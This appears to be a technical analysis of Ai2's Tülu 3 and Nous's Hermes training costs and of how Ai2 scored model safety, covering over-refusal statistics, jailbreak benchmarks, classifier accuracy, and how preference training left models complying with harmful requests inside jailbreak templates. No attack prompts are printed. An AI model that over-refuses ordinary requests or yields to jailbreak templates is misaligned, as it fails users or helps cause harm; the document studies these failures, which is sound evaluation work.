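A value model as large as the policy would have taken another 6.48 terabytes of memory for training and roughly doubled the computation. Ai2's 8B value model needed about 0.13 terabytes. Using the smaller model may have made the training signal worse, because it had to predict whether a much stronger model would finish a solution correctly. Ai2 published no comparison at 405B and suggested larger value models or GRPO for future work.

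Each step took about 550 seconds to generate answers, 25 to copy weights and 1,500 to train. Run one after another, these stages take 2,075 seconds per step, or 43.2 hours for 75 steps. Ai2 reports 46 hours, and restarts and other interruptions could explain the difference.

However, Ai2 designed its software to generate and train at the same time. While the 240 GPUs train on one batch, the other 16 generate the next. The answers therefore come from a slightly older policy, and Ai2 always trained on the second-latest batch to keep this delay constant. With full overlap, a step would take about 1,525 seconds and the whole run 31.8 hours, which leaves 14 hours unexplained. Hardware failures and communication errors forced fairly frequent restarts, which could account for some of that time. The run may also have continued for a few steps after the last saved checkpoint. The published times don't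 show how much time the overlap saved.

Training was inefficient. Even if every prompt and answer had reached its length limit, 3,072 tokens in total, updating the policy in 1,500 seconds would have used only about 4% of the GPUs' peak speed. One likely reason is that each GPU had only about eight answers to process per step. Collecting the weights of a 405B model from 240 GPUs takes just as long for short answers as for long ones, so short answers leave the GPUs waiting for weights.

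### What the runs cost

These are the times that the two groups report for their final runs:

| Run | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B, SFT | 32 | 6 | 192 |
| Tülu 8B, DPO | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Tülu 8B, RLVR | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| Tülu 70B, SFT | 64 | 50 | 3,200 |
| Tülu 70B, DPO | 64 | 19 | 1,216 |
| Tülu 70B, RLVR | 48 | 60 | 2,880 |
| Tülu 405B, RLVR | 256 | 46 | 11,776 |
| Hermes 405B, SFT | 128 | 16 | 2,086 |

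Meta's pre-training run took 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 2,600 times as many as Ai2's reinforcement learning run and 14,800 times as many as Nous's final run. Meta's figure looks sound, since its paper gives a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 26 million GPU-hours without interruptions at a typical speed of 400 trillion operations per second per GPU.

Ai2 did not publish times for SFT and DPO at 405B. If training time grew in proportion to model size from 70B, SFT took about 18,500 GPU-hours and DPO about 7,000, which would bring all three stages to around 37,000. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $110,000, compared with about $6,000 for Nous's final run and $93 million for Meta's pre-training. The projects cost more because these estimates leave out staff, failed runs, experiments, testing, and fees for answers from commercial models.

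### How cost limited the experiments

By the same estimate, one SFT run at 405B took as much compute as 96 runs at 8B, so Ai2 did most of its experiments on the 8B model. Compute also influenced its choice of methods. In a comparison earlier in the project, PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many GPU-hours. Lambert and colleagues say that more tuning might have improved PPO's scores.

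Ai2's choice of preference data changed even between 8B and 70B. It tried at least 14 mixtures, mostly on the 8B model, and their average scores ranged only from 60.5 to 62.3. The mixture it chose for the 8B model included 19,890 pairs built around checkable instructions and left out 82,783 pairs with unused WildChat prompts. The 70B mixture left out the first set and included the second. This is a reason to doubt that the best data at 8B are also the best at 405B, where Ai2 published no such comparison.

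The learning rate mattered even more. With the best 70B preference mixture, changing the DPO learning rate raised the average score from 71.1 to 74.4. With another mixture, the rate that had done worse did better. For 405B, Ai2 kept the 70B model's rate but doubled the batch size, and that combination may have contributed to the drop in the MATH score during DPO.

Ai2 also didn't repeat any 405B runs, so it couldn't measure how much chance affected the results. At the smaller sizes it repeated SFT with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Five 8B models had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, while three 70B models ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. Ai2 kept the best run at each of these sizes. The 2.6-point spread at 70B is larger than the final Tülu 405B model's 1.9-point lead over Instruct. The averages cover different benchmarks and training stages,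 so the spread isn't an error bar for that lead, but it shows that the seed alone can change the average score by as much as finished models differ.

Nous's experiments had similar limits. The learning rate it chose at 8B did not suit the 405B model, and it published no experiments on the data mixture at any size, so neither project shows which parts of its data helped the 405B model.

Some of Ai2's findings at 8B probably carry over to larger models. Removing the mathematics data from SFT lowered the 8B model's MATH score from 31.5 to 23.5, and such data would probably help a larger model too. But the benefit could be much smaller, because a larger model starts with more knowledge. Repeating this experiment at 405B would take up to 18,500 GPU-hours, more than the whole reinforcement learning run.

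## How refusal was measured

Ai2's averages for the 405B models cover nine benchmarks, none of them about safety. Ai2 also gave each model a separate safety score, which depends mostly on how often the model refuses harmful requests and less on how often it answers harmless ones.

### The six benchmarks

Lambert and colleagues built the score from six sets of prompts. Some prompts ask outright for something harmful. Others are adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, which disguise the request or surround it with text intended to get past the model's training.

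| Benchmark | Prompts | Kind of prompt | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 | Harmful requests, from cybercrime to copyrighted text | Refuse |
| XSTest | 450 | 200 harmful requests, 250 harmless ones with similar wording | Refuse the harmful, answer the harmless |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | 55% direct, 45% adversarial | Refuse |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 | Harmful requests using 13 jailbreak methods | Refuse |
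| DoAnythingNow | 300 | HarmBench requests inside jailbreak templates | Refuse |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,210 | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless adversarial prompts | Refuse the harmful, answer the harmless |

The question about killing weevils in a bag of rice would fit well among XSTest's harmless prompts. *XSTest* (2023) calls a model's oversensitivity to words like "killing" lexical overfitting. One version of Llama 2 refused to answer how to blow up a balloon, calling the question "not meaningful".

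WildGuardTest also contains harmless prompts, but Ai2 presumably scored only the harmful ones. Its 70B model refused 98.9% of the scored prompts, and a model that also refused nearly all harmless prompts could not have scored 92.4% on XSTest.

The model writes one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. The safety score is the average of the six percentages, not weighted by benchmark size, so a single answer on DoAnythingNow affects the score at least seven times as much as an answer to a harmful prompt on WildJailbreakTest.

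Some of the six benchmarks also share sources. DoAnythingNow reuses requests from HarmBench, so a model that handles those requests well gains on both benchmarks. The adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest come from WildTeaming, a method that collects jailbreak tactics from real conversations and applies them to other requests.

### How a classifier recognises a refusal

The benchmarks contain about 5,400 prompts, and Ai2 labeled the answers with a classifier called WildGuard. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier on 86,759 examples, starting from Mistral 7B, a small open model. It takes a prompt and an answer and labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Ai2's safety score uses only the refusal label.

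A harm label alone can't detect over-refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), a correct answer and a pointless refusal are both harmless.

Rao and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took several classifiers built to detect harm and counted every harmless answer as a refusal. They then compared the results with human labels, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

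Precision, $P$, is the share of supposed refusals that really are refusals. Recall, $R$, is the share of real refusals that the method finds. These are some of the F1 scores, in percent:

| Method | Harmful prompts only | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 94.0 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 93.9 | 92.4 |
| MD-Judge (harm classifier) | 85.7 | 55.5 |
| List of refusal phrases | 67.8 | 66.3 |

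MD-Judge was fairly good at detecting refusals on harmful prompts, where an answer that isn't harmful is usually a refusal. With harmless prompts included, it did worse than a list of phrases. WildGuard was much better than both and, on harmful prompts, as good as GPT-4. It was weaker than GPT-4 on answers to XSTest, one of the two benchmarks Ai2 used to detect over-refusal, scoring 92.8 to GPT-4's 98.1.

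People do not always agree on what counts as a refusal either. Three annotators labelled each answer in WildGuard's test set, and their agreement on refusals was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The definition matters most for mixed answers. Rao and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it redirects the user to something else or declines only part of the request. If an answer states a refusal but then provides the help anyway, they count it as compliance.

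### How safety changes the ranking

These are Ai2's published results for the final Tülu model and three models from other developers:

| Model | Safety score | Average without safety | Average with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 86.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 86.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 75.9 |

Tülu's published lead over DeepSeek V3 is 4.8 points, which shrinks to 1.0 point when safety scores are excluded. Including them also moves DeepSeek from third place to fourth, behind Instruct.

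DeepSeek's published average of 75.9 is probably an error. Its nine other scores add up to 710.8, so a safety score of 72.2 gives an average of 78.3. The same calculation reproduces the published averages of the other three models. An average of 75.9 would require a safety score of about 48, so Ai2 may have corrected the safety score without updating the average. With an average of 78.3, DeepSeek trails Tülu by 2.4 points and still trails Instruct, but by 0.7 points rather than 3.1.

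Tülu and Instruct are effectively tied on safety. Their scores differ by 0.1 points, and with this many prompts the sampling error of a score near 87 is roughly 0.6 points. DeepSeek's deficit of 14.5 points is far too large to be sampling error.

### What a model that refused everything would score

Only XSTest and WildJailbreakTest include harmless prompts that count towards the score. A model that refused every request would get 100% on the other four benchmarks. On XSTest it would get 44.4%, for the 200 harmful prompts out of 450. Its result on WildJailbreakTest would be 50% if the harmful and harmless prompts each make up half of the score, and 90.5% if all prompts count equally. In the first case, its safety score would be:

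$$\frac{4 \times 100 + 44.4 + 50}{6} = 82.4$$

In the second case it would be 89.2. Instruct and Tülu fall between these two figures, and DeepSeek V3 falls below both. A model that answered every request would score 17.6 or 10.8.

The lower figure for constant refusal is more likely to be right. Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, refused only 16% of the prompts in DoAnythingNow but scored 50.7 on WildJailbreakTest, and none of the smaller models in Ai2's tables scored lower on that test. These scores are what one would expect if a model that answered every prompt earned 50%. If every prompt had equal weight, such a model would earn only 9.5%.

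A model can refuse moderately more harmless prompts without lowering its overall safety score. Suppose training makes it refuse a further 20% of XSTest's harmless prompts. This lowers the safety score by 1.9 points, but refusing 11% more of the prompts in DoAnythingNow makes up the difference. The mathematics and coding benchmarks would not reveal the change, because they contain few questions that resemble harmful requests. Tülu and Instruct do not refuse everything, since such a model would fail Ai2's other nine benchmarks, and the 70B versions of both scored at least 87% on XSTest. To make moderate over-refusal visible, the safety score should appear alongside separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts.

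### Training and testing on related prompts

Before Tülu 3, Ai2 developed the datasets WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, as well as WildGuard, the classifier that labelled the answers. The two datasets provided much of Tülu's safety data, with 50,000 prompts each for supervised fine-tuning, and each also has a test set among the six benchmarks. Ai2 trained WildGuard on the training part of WildGuardMix.

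Ai2 looked for copied test prompts with its 8-gram method and found many:

| Training dataset | Benchmark | Share of test prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | DoAnythingNow | 54.0% |
| WildGuardMix | DoAnythingNow | 39.7% |
| WildGuardMix | JailbreakTrigger | 19.0% |
| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | JailbreakTrigger | 9.0% |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | 8.2% |
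| WildJailbreak | HarmBench | 6.3% |

The figures for DoAnythingNow are high because a jailbreak template can be much longer than the request inside it, so two prompts with the same template match even if they ask for different things. Ai2 removed the matching training prompts, which made up 5.4% of the WildChat data, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 0.7% of WildJailbreak.

Lambert and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that WildGuard and WildJailbreak are popular training datasets, but say that they use only the test prompts, have the model write new answers, and check these with a classifier. Together with the removal of matches, this is a good answer to the charge that Tülu memorised the test. But the training and test prompts still resemble each other, because WildTeaming applied the same collection of tactics to both. Tülu was therefore trained on the kinds of disguise used in the test, while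 other developers' models may have had much less of this training.

The results for the 70B models suggest that it mattered. Ai2 published their scores on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 97.8 | 86.3 | 80.6 |
| XSTest | 92.4 | 93.6 | 87.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 98.9 | 93.1 | 81.3 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 86.7 | 89.8 | 71.0 |
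| DoAnythingNow | 67.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.2 | 66.0 | 59.2 |
| Average | 88.3 | 87.0 | 76.5 |

Tülu led Qwen by 20 points on WildJailbreakTest and trailed it by 26 on DoAnythingNow. Without the two benchmarks that have sister datasets in Tülu's training, Qwen would lead Tülu 90.8 to 86.2, and Tülu's lead over Meta's model would shrink from 11.8 points to 6.5. The ranking of two good models can depend on who wrote the test. DeepSeek's deficit at 405B is harder to explain this way, because it totals 87 points across the six benchmarks, while Qwen trailed Tülu by only 26 on the two with sister datasets.

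A safety benchmark that Ai2 had not used during development would have been a better check. Lambert and colleagues held out such benchmarks for every other skill but not for safety, so they would not have noticed overfitting like that they found on MATH.

### Refusal and harm

Most people care whether an answer could help someone do harm, and a refusal label is a convenient substitute for measuring that. If a model responds to a request for propaganda by explaining why the claim is false, WildGuard may label the response as compliance, and the model loses credit even though nobody was harmed.

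*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) sorts answers into complete refusal, partial refusal, no refusal and failure, where failure means that the model wrote something irrelevant or merely repeated the instructions. A classifier with only two labels has to count these failures as either refusal or compliance, so a confused model can look safe or dangerous depending on which label they get.

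A model that declines because it doesn't know the answer may be mistaken for a safe one. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, labels safety refusals separately from refusals for lack of information. Those models have more reason to say that information is missing, so the distinction probably matters less for Ai2's prompts.

Answers that give partial help are the hardest to classify. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a refusal judge that gave false positives when a model declined and then added general information about the harmful topic, so the researchers had to rewrite the judge's instructions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of more than 7.1 million answers, used two language models from different families as judges. The judges agreed much more often on borderline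 answers after the researchers reduced the three original categories to safe and unsafe. Using two labels makes the measurement more consistent, but they don't distinguish between a bare refusal, a useful warning and a half-answer.

### How far to trust the labels

Later studies give a better idea of how often such labels are wrong. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 answers from 32 models and agreed on 90.5% of them before discussing the rest. GPT-4o matched their final labels 94% of the time. A list of refusal phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. The list's F1 score works out to about 70%, close to what Rao and colleagues found for their own list.

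*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found the opposite error. Its list of phrases overcounted refusals by including standard disclaimers in otherwise helpful answers, while small open judges tended to miss indirect refusals. Both findings can be true because models phrase things differently, so the same method can overcount refusals for one model and undercount them for another.

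The effect on a score is simple to calculate. Suppose a model truly refuses a share $p$ of the harmful prompts. If a classifier recognises a share $s$ of the refusals and mistakes a share $f$ of the other answers for refusals, the measured rate is:

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, a true refusal rate of 90% is measured as 86%, and a true rate of 70% as 68%. If the error rates are the same for every model, they narrow the gaps between models but don't change their order. If two models both refused about 91% of harmful prompts, WildGuard would have to miss 5% of one model's refusals and 21% of the other's to produce a gap as large as the one between Tülu and DeepSeek. That seems unlikely for a classifier this accurate, though most of the answers in its training data came from small models from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model may refuse in ways those answers don't cover.

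WildGuard's verdicts have mostly matched those of newer judges. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that WildGuard agreed with one newer classifier on 91.2% of 467 answers to harmful requests, and with another on 95.0% of 3,498 answers to harmless ones. Switching judges changed the measured compliance of the paper's own safeguard by at most 0.65 points, but that safeguard let only about 2% of harmful requests through, which left little room for a larger change.

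Ai2 relied on one classifier of its own. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes an emerging standard of using several judges from different companies, taking a majority vote, and publishing a measure of their agreement. Because the model weights and test code are public, a newer panel of judges could relabel the model's answers at modest cost.

### Fixed prompts and persistent users

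Ai2 ran HarmBench as a fixed list of requests, but *HarmBench* (2024) introduces it as a framework for comparing automated attacks. Its first evaluation covered 18 attack methods and 33 language models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the benchmark's main purpose as measuring whether refusals hold up under adversarial pressure. Unlike a fixed list, an automated attack can adapt its wording to the model it is testing.

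Repeated attempts alone make a harmful response much more likely. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 3% of the time and a user makes 50 independent attempts. By the same reasoning as for pass@k, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or 78%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a user who learns from each refusal could also succeed more often. The four adversarial benchmarks in Ai2's score test resistance to known tactics, but they give little indication of how a model would respond to someone who keeps looking for new ones.

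The score also covers only English prompts. In *AfriGuard* (2026), models refused unsafe requests more often in English translation than in the original African languages. A high score in English may therefore overstate how reliably a model refuses unsafe requests in other languages.

The score also covers only the model, whereas a complete product may have filters around it. Rao and colleagues added a filter, WildGuard, to a small Tülu 2 model that had answered 79.8% of WildJailbreak's harmful test prompts. The filter reduced this to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0.0% to 0.4%. These figures probably overstate the filter's effectiveness, because WildGuard was trained on prompts made with the same method as the test prompts.

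Other evaluations from the period had similar limits. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) used five benchmarks, including HarmBench, XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests. It cites a count by Röttger and colleagues, who found that developers had evaluated leading models with only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Fixed tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page marks that benchmark, a set of 100 blunt requests, as saturated after tests of 81 models. Tülu's 70B model was already close to the maximum on HarmBench and WildGuardTest, so those two benchmarks could hardly show further improvement.

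## The safety data in Tülu 3 and its effect

Ai2 included 110,983 safety prompts in its SFT data, 11.8% of the total. They came from three datasets that its researchers had helped to build earlier in 2024:

| Dataset | SFT prompts | Share of all SFT prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 1.2% | Requests that a model should not simply carry out, harmful or not |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 5.3% | Synthetic requests, direct and disguised, harmful and harmless |
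| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 5.3% | Synthetic requests, real conversations and prompts written by annotators |

### Reasons to decline other than harm

Besides harmful requests, Lambert and colleagues list incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate and humanizing requests among CoCoNot's categories. An incomplete request might ask how much rice to cook without giving the number of guests, and an unsupported one might ask a text-only model to look at the pan. An indeterminate request asks for something nobody can know, and a humanizing one might ask what the model had for dinner. For most of these, a good response is a question or a correction rather than a flat refusal.

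The six benchmarks in Ai2's safety score don't test these four categories, so the score doesn't measure part of what the CoCoNot data was meant to teach. CoCoNot also has contrastive prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble the ones a model should decline. Lambert and colleagues report that such prompts helped prevent over-refusal but give no figures for the effect.

### The four kinds of prompt in WildJailbreak

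WildJailbreak uses the same idea on a larger scale. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers, of which Ai2 used about a fifth for Tülu 3. The prompts are of four kinds, shown here with the earlier rice examples:

| | Harmful (the model should refuse) | Harmless (the model should answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A question about poisoning dinner guests | A question about killing weevils in a bag of rice |
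| Disguised | The poisoning question inside a long role-play | The weevil question inside a similar role-play |

The researchers collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, keeping only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a small Tülu 2 model. With GPT-4's help, they found 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in these 16,854 prompts and grouped them into 5,688 distinct tactics. Language models then rewrote plain requests using several tactics at once.

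The real prompts averaged 6.3 tactics each. Samples from three older safety datasets averaged about two, so a model trained only on those datasets would have had few examples of elaborately disguised requests.

To measure the effect of WildJailbreak, the researchers mixed different amounts of it into Tülu 2's general training data. Adding more WildJailbreak gradually made the models safer against both direct and disguised requests, with little or no loss on more than 15 tests of general skills. Training on either type of request alone also helped with the other, but training on both gave the strongest protection.

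### Why harmless look-alikes reduce over-refusal

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 prompts with the word "kill", all harmful and all answered with a refusal. A model can fit these examples perfectly by refusing whenever the word appears, but it will then refuse the weevil question too.

Now add harmless prompts that contain "kill" and have ordinary answers. If a share $q$ of all the prompts with this word are harmful, a model that relies only on the word does best by refusing with probability $q$. Its average loss from choosing between a refusal and an answer is then:

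$$-q \log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

The loss is zero when there are no look-alikes ($q = 1$), but it is already 0.33 when only a tenth of the prompts are harmless ($q = 0.9$) and 0.69 when half are ($q = 0.5$). The model can reduce this loss only by using the rest of the sentence, such as whether it mentions weevils or guests.

Disguised harmless prompts guard against another shortcut. Without them, a model could learn to refuse every long role-play, because all the role-plays in its safety data would be harmful.

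Tülu 3's results on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, suggest that the safety data limited over-refusal. After SFT, the 8B model responded correctly to 90.4% of the 450 prompts, which leaves about 43 errors. Even if all of these were refusals of harmless prompts, the model would have refused only about 17% of the 250 harmless ones. Ai2 did not publish a run without the harmless look-alike prompts in the training data, so it is unclear how much they reduced over-refusal.

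### Refusals written by GPT-4o

Han, Rao and colleagues built WildGuardMix to train and test the WildGuard classifier. Poor answers can still be useful for this because the classifier only has to label them, but Tülu would learn to write answers like them. Lambert and colleagues considered the original answers too weak to train Tülu because they came from a weaker model, so they had GPT-4o write new ones.

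GPT-4o therefore wrote the responses to about 45% of Tülu's safety prompts, and Tülu learned from them which borderline requests to refuse and which to answer. Anyone can read these examples, but they don't fully explain Tülu's behavior, because OpenAI has not released the data that taught GPT-4o which requests to refuse.

GPT-4o may also have complied with some of the harmful prompts. Lambert and colleagues say they removed empty answers and answers that mentioned models or their developers, but neither filter would catch a harmful answer.

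In Ai2's tests, however, the 8B Tülu model scored higher on safety after SFT (93.1) than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (90.9). The other two datasets and the similarity between Tülu's training prompts and the test prompts may have contributed to the difference.

### What happened without the safety data

To measure what the three datasets contributed, Ai2 retrained the 8B model on the SFT mixture without them:

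| Benchmark | All SFT data | Without safety data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 93.1 | 74.7 | −18.4 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | −0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 45.5 | −1.3 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.5 | +0.2 |
| BigBenchHard | 67.9 | 68.3 | +0.4 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 61.3 | 59.4 | −1.9 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.9 | +0.7 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 32.6 | +1.1 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.5 | −1.7 |
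| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 79.6 | −1.8 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 71.0 | −1.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that the safety data were "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that they changed the safety score but had little effect on other skills. In the table, removing the safety data lowered the average of the eleven other benchmarks by 0.6 points, so there is no sign that teaching refusals made the model less capable. It may even have helped slightly, though the ablation also removed an eighth of the training data, and Ai2 found that more SFT data of any kind tended to raise the average.

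The result also held on tests that Ai2 had not used during development. The average over five of these was 29.9 with the safety data and 29.7 without it. The Tülu 2 experiments in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* are consistent with this, although some of the same researchers worked on both projects.

Ai2 tested the claim only at 8B, only after SFT, and with eleven other benchmarks that would hardly register over-refusal. The claim also holds in only one direction, because changing the general data did affect safety. Removing the 100,000 WildChat conversations instead raised the safety score from 93.1 to 95.2 and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 7.5, so the real conversations made the model a better assistant but slightly less likely to refuse.

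### Why the score was still 74.7

Even without any of the three datasets, the 8B model scored about as well on safety as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (75.2) and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct (75.0). A model that answered every request would score only 17.6 under the more likely scoring method. Most of Tülu's tendency to refuse therefore came from outside its safety data.

The general SFT data are one likely source. WildChat contains GPT-4's answers to real users, some of whom asked for harmful things, and GPT-4 must have refused many of those requests. Ai2 removed answers that mentioned OpenAI, which would have eliminated only those refusals that named the company. Other datasets in the mixture and the web text Meta used in pre-training may also contain refusals.

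Pre-training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ai2 tested two other models that outside groups had fine-tuned from Llama 8B base models, and their safety scores were much lower:

| 8B model after SFT | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3, all data | 93.1 |
| Tülu 3, without safety data | 74.7 |
| Tülu 2 | 70.7 |
| MAmmoTH2 | 47.8 |
| RLHFlow SFT V2 | 43.5 |

Some of these models started from Llama 3.0 instead of 3.1, but the large spread between them suggests that ordinary fine-tuning data can teach a model to refuse often or rarely, even if nobody chose the data for that purpose.

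Removing WildChat raised the safety score, and it is unclear why. The conversations may contain both refusals, which help when a model has no other examples, and compliant answers, which do harm once it has better ones. Removing WildChat and the safety data together would test this, but Ai2 published no such run. It also didn't remove the three safety datasets one at a time, so the 18.4 points can't be divided among them. Ai2 did release the weights of the model trained without safety data, so others can test which requests it still refuses.

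### How the later stages changed the score

The safety score was highest right after SFT at all three sizes:

| Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −7.6 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | −6.1 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | −1.0 |

DPO caused most of the decline. RLVR lowered the score a little further at 8B and 70B, and at 405B it coincided with a small rise. The separate benchmarks, which Lambert and colleagues give for the two smaller models, show where the losses occurred:

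| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B final | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| DoAnythingNow | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |

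Tülu still recognised harmful requests after preference training, but it became much easier to jailbreak with templates. The final 70B model refused almost as many of HarmBench's direct requests as it had after SFT. On DoAnythingNow, which puts such requests inside jailbreak templates, its compliance rose from about 19 of 300 prompts after SFT to about 97 in the final version. This benchmark alone accounts for three quarters of the drop in the 70B model's average safety score during DPO, and just over half of the 8B model's.

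XSTest scores rose during DPO at both sizes. The models probably refused fewer harmless prompts, since they were also refusing less on most other benchmarks. A small part of the change was therefore an improvement, but the losses on DoAnythingNow were much larger.

An appendix breaks down the 8B model's HarmBench results by type of harm. The percentages imply that the model complied with 5 requests after SFT and 17 in its final version, and that 11 of those 17 asked for misinformation. Its refusal rate for misinformation requests fell from 100% after SFT to 79.6% in the final version. For requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, the rate fell only from 100% to 97.6%, a difference of one prompt. Requests for misinformation often resemble ordinary writing tasks, such as writing an article or a speech, and preference training had made Tülu much better at such tasks.

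During RLVR, the 8B model lost another 7.7 points on DoAnythingNow, while the 70B model lost 1.3. The 70B policy hardly changed in this stage, so its score had little chance to fall. The 8B policy changed more, and on half of its prompts it was rewarded for following formatting instructions. The 405B model, which Ai2 trained on mathematics alone in this stage, gained 1.2 points, a rise small enough to be mostly chance.

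Ai2 says on its download page that the Tülu 3 models have "limited safety training" and can produce problematic outputs, especially when a user tries to get them. The DoAnythingNow results support this warning, even though the models were trained on many safety prompts.

### Possible causes of the loss during preference training

Ai2's method of choosing preferred answers may have weakened refusals. GPT-4o rated each answer on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, none of which covers whether the answer could do harm. Its instructions were to give an answer that declines a 3 out of 5 for honesty, and to give an answer that doesn't address the task at all a 1 for instruction-following.

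Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour. One model refuses politely and another writes the letter. Under a literal reading of the rating instructions, the refusal might score 1 for instruction-following, 2 for helpfulness, 3 for honesty and 5 for truthfulness, averaging 2.75. The letter might score 5 for instruction-following, 4 for helpfulness and 5 for truthfulness, averaging 4.67, with no honesty rating because the instructions exempt creative writing. Ai2's pipeline would then choose the letter and might select the refusal as the rejected answer, and DPO would train Tülu to prefer writing the letter.

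Such pairs could easily have arisen. One of the models that wrote the answers, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, complied with 19% of the HarmBench requests in Ai2's tests. If four models each complied independently with 20% of harmful requests, at least one would comply 59% of the time. In some pairs, one answer came from Tülu's own SFT model, which nearly always refused direct harmful requests, so preferring a harmful answer to its refusal would have trained Tülu against refusing.

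This is an inference from the instructions, and Ai2 did not report testing it. GPT-4o has had its own safety training and may have marked harmful answers down without being told to. Direct refusals were also almost as frequent after DPO at 70B, which would be surprising if the preference data had often favoured compliance. Another judge would probably have made little difference, since the safety scores in Ai2's comparison of five judges ranged only from 61.6 to 62.8. However, all five presumably used the same four criteria, so the comparison can't rule out an effect from the criteria themselves.

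Another possibility is that Tülu became more likely to follow instructions in general. This would explain why jailbreak templates did so much more damage than direct requests, since a template is largely a list of instructions about how to respond. Many of the preference pairs rewarded following instructions carefully, and pairs built specifically around constraints made up 35% of the 8B mixture. But constraint pairs made up only 23% of the 70B mixture, and the 70B model lost more on DoAnythingNow during DPO than the 8B model did, so the share of these pairs can't be the only factor.

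The preference data may also have contained too few safety prompts to maintain what SFT had taught. Lambert and colleagues list 63,695 safety prompts for use in DPO, 15% of all the prompts listed. Both final mixtures are smaller than the full list, and they do not say how many safety prompts remained. In some experiments they added CoCoNot as a separate component, but it doesn't appear as one in the final mixtures.

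Ai2 chose its mixture mainly for the best average over twelve benchmarks, and safety counted for only one twelfth of that average, so this method would not have prevented the loss. At 8B, safety fell 5.9 points during DPO, which lowered the average by only 0.5 points, while the gain on AlpacaEval 2 raised it by 1.8. A developer who cared more about resistance to jailbreaks could have set a minimum safety score or given safety more weight.

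The preference datasets are public, so anyone could count how often the preferred answer to a harmful prompt complies while the rejected one refuses. If this is common, the rating criteria are a likely cause, but if it is rare, obedience or a shortage of safety pairs is the better explanation.

### Why the 405B model scored lower than the 70B model

The final 405B model scored 86.7 on safety and the 70B model 88.3, even though Ai2 used nearly the same recipe for both. The difference arose during SFT, after which the 405B model scored 87.7 and the 70B model 94.4. The later stages narrowed the gap from 6.7 points to 1.6.

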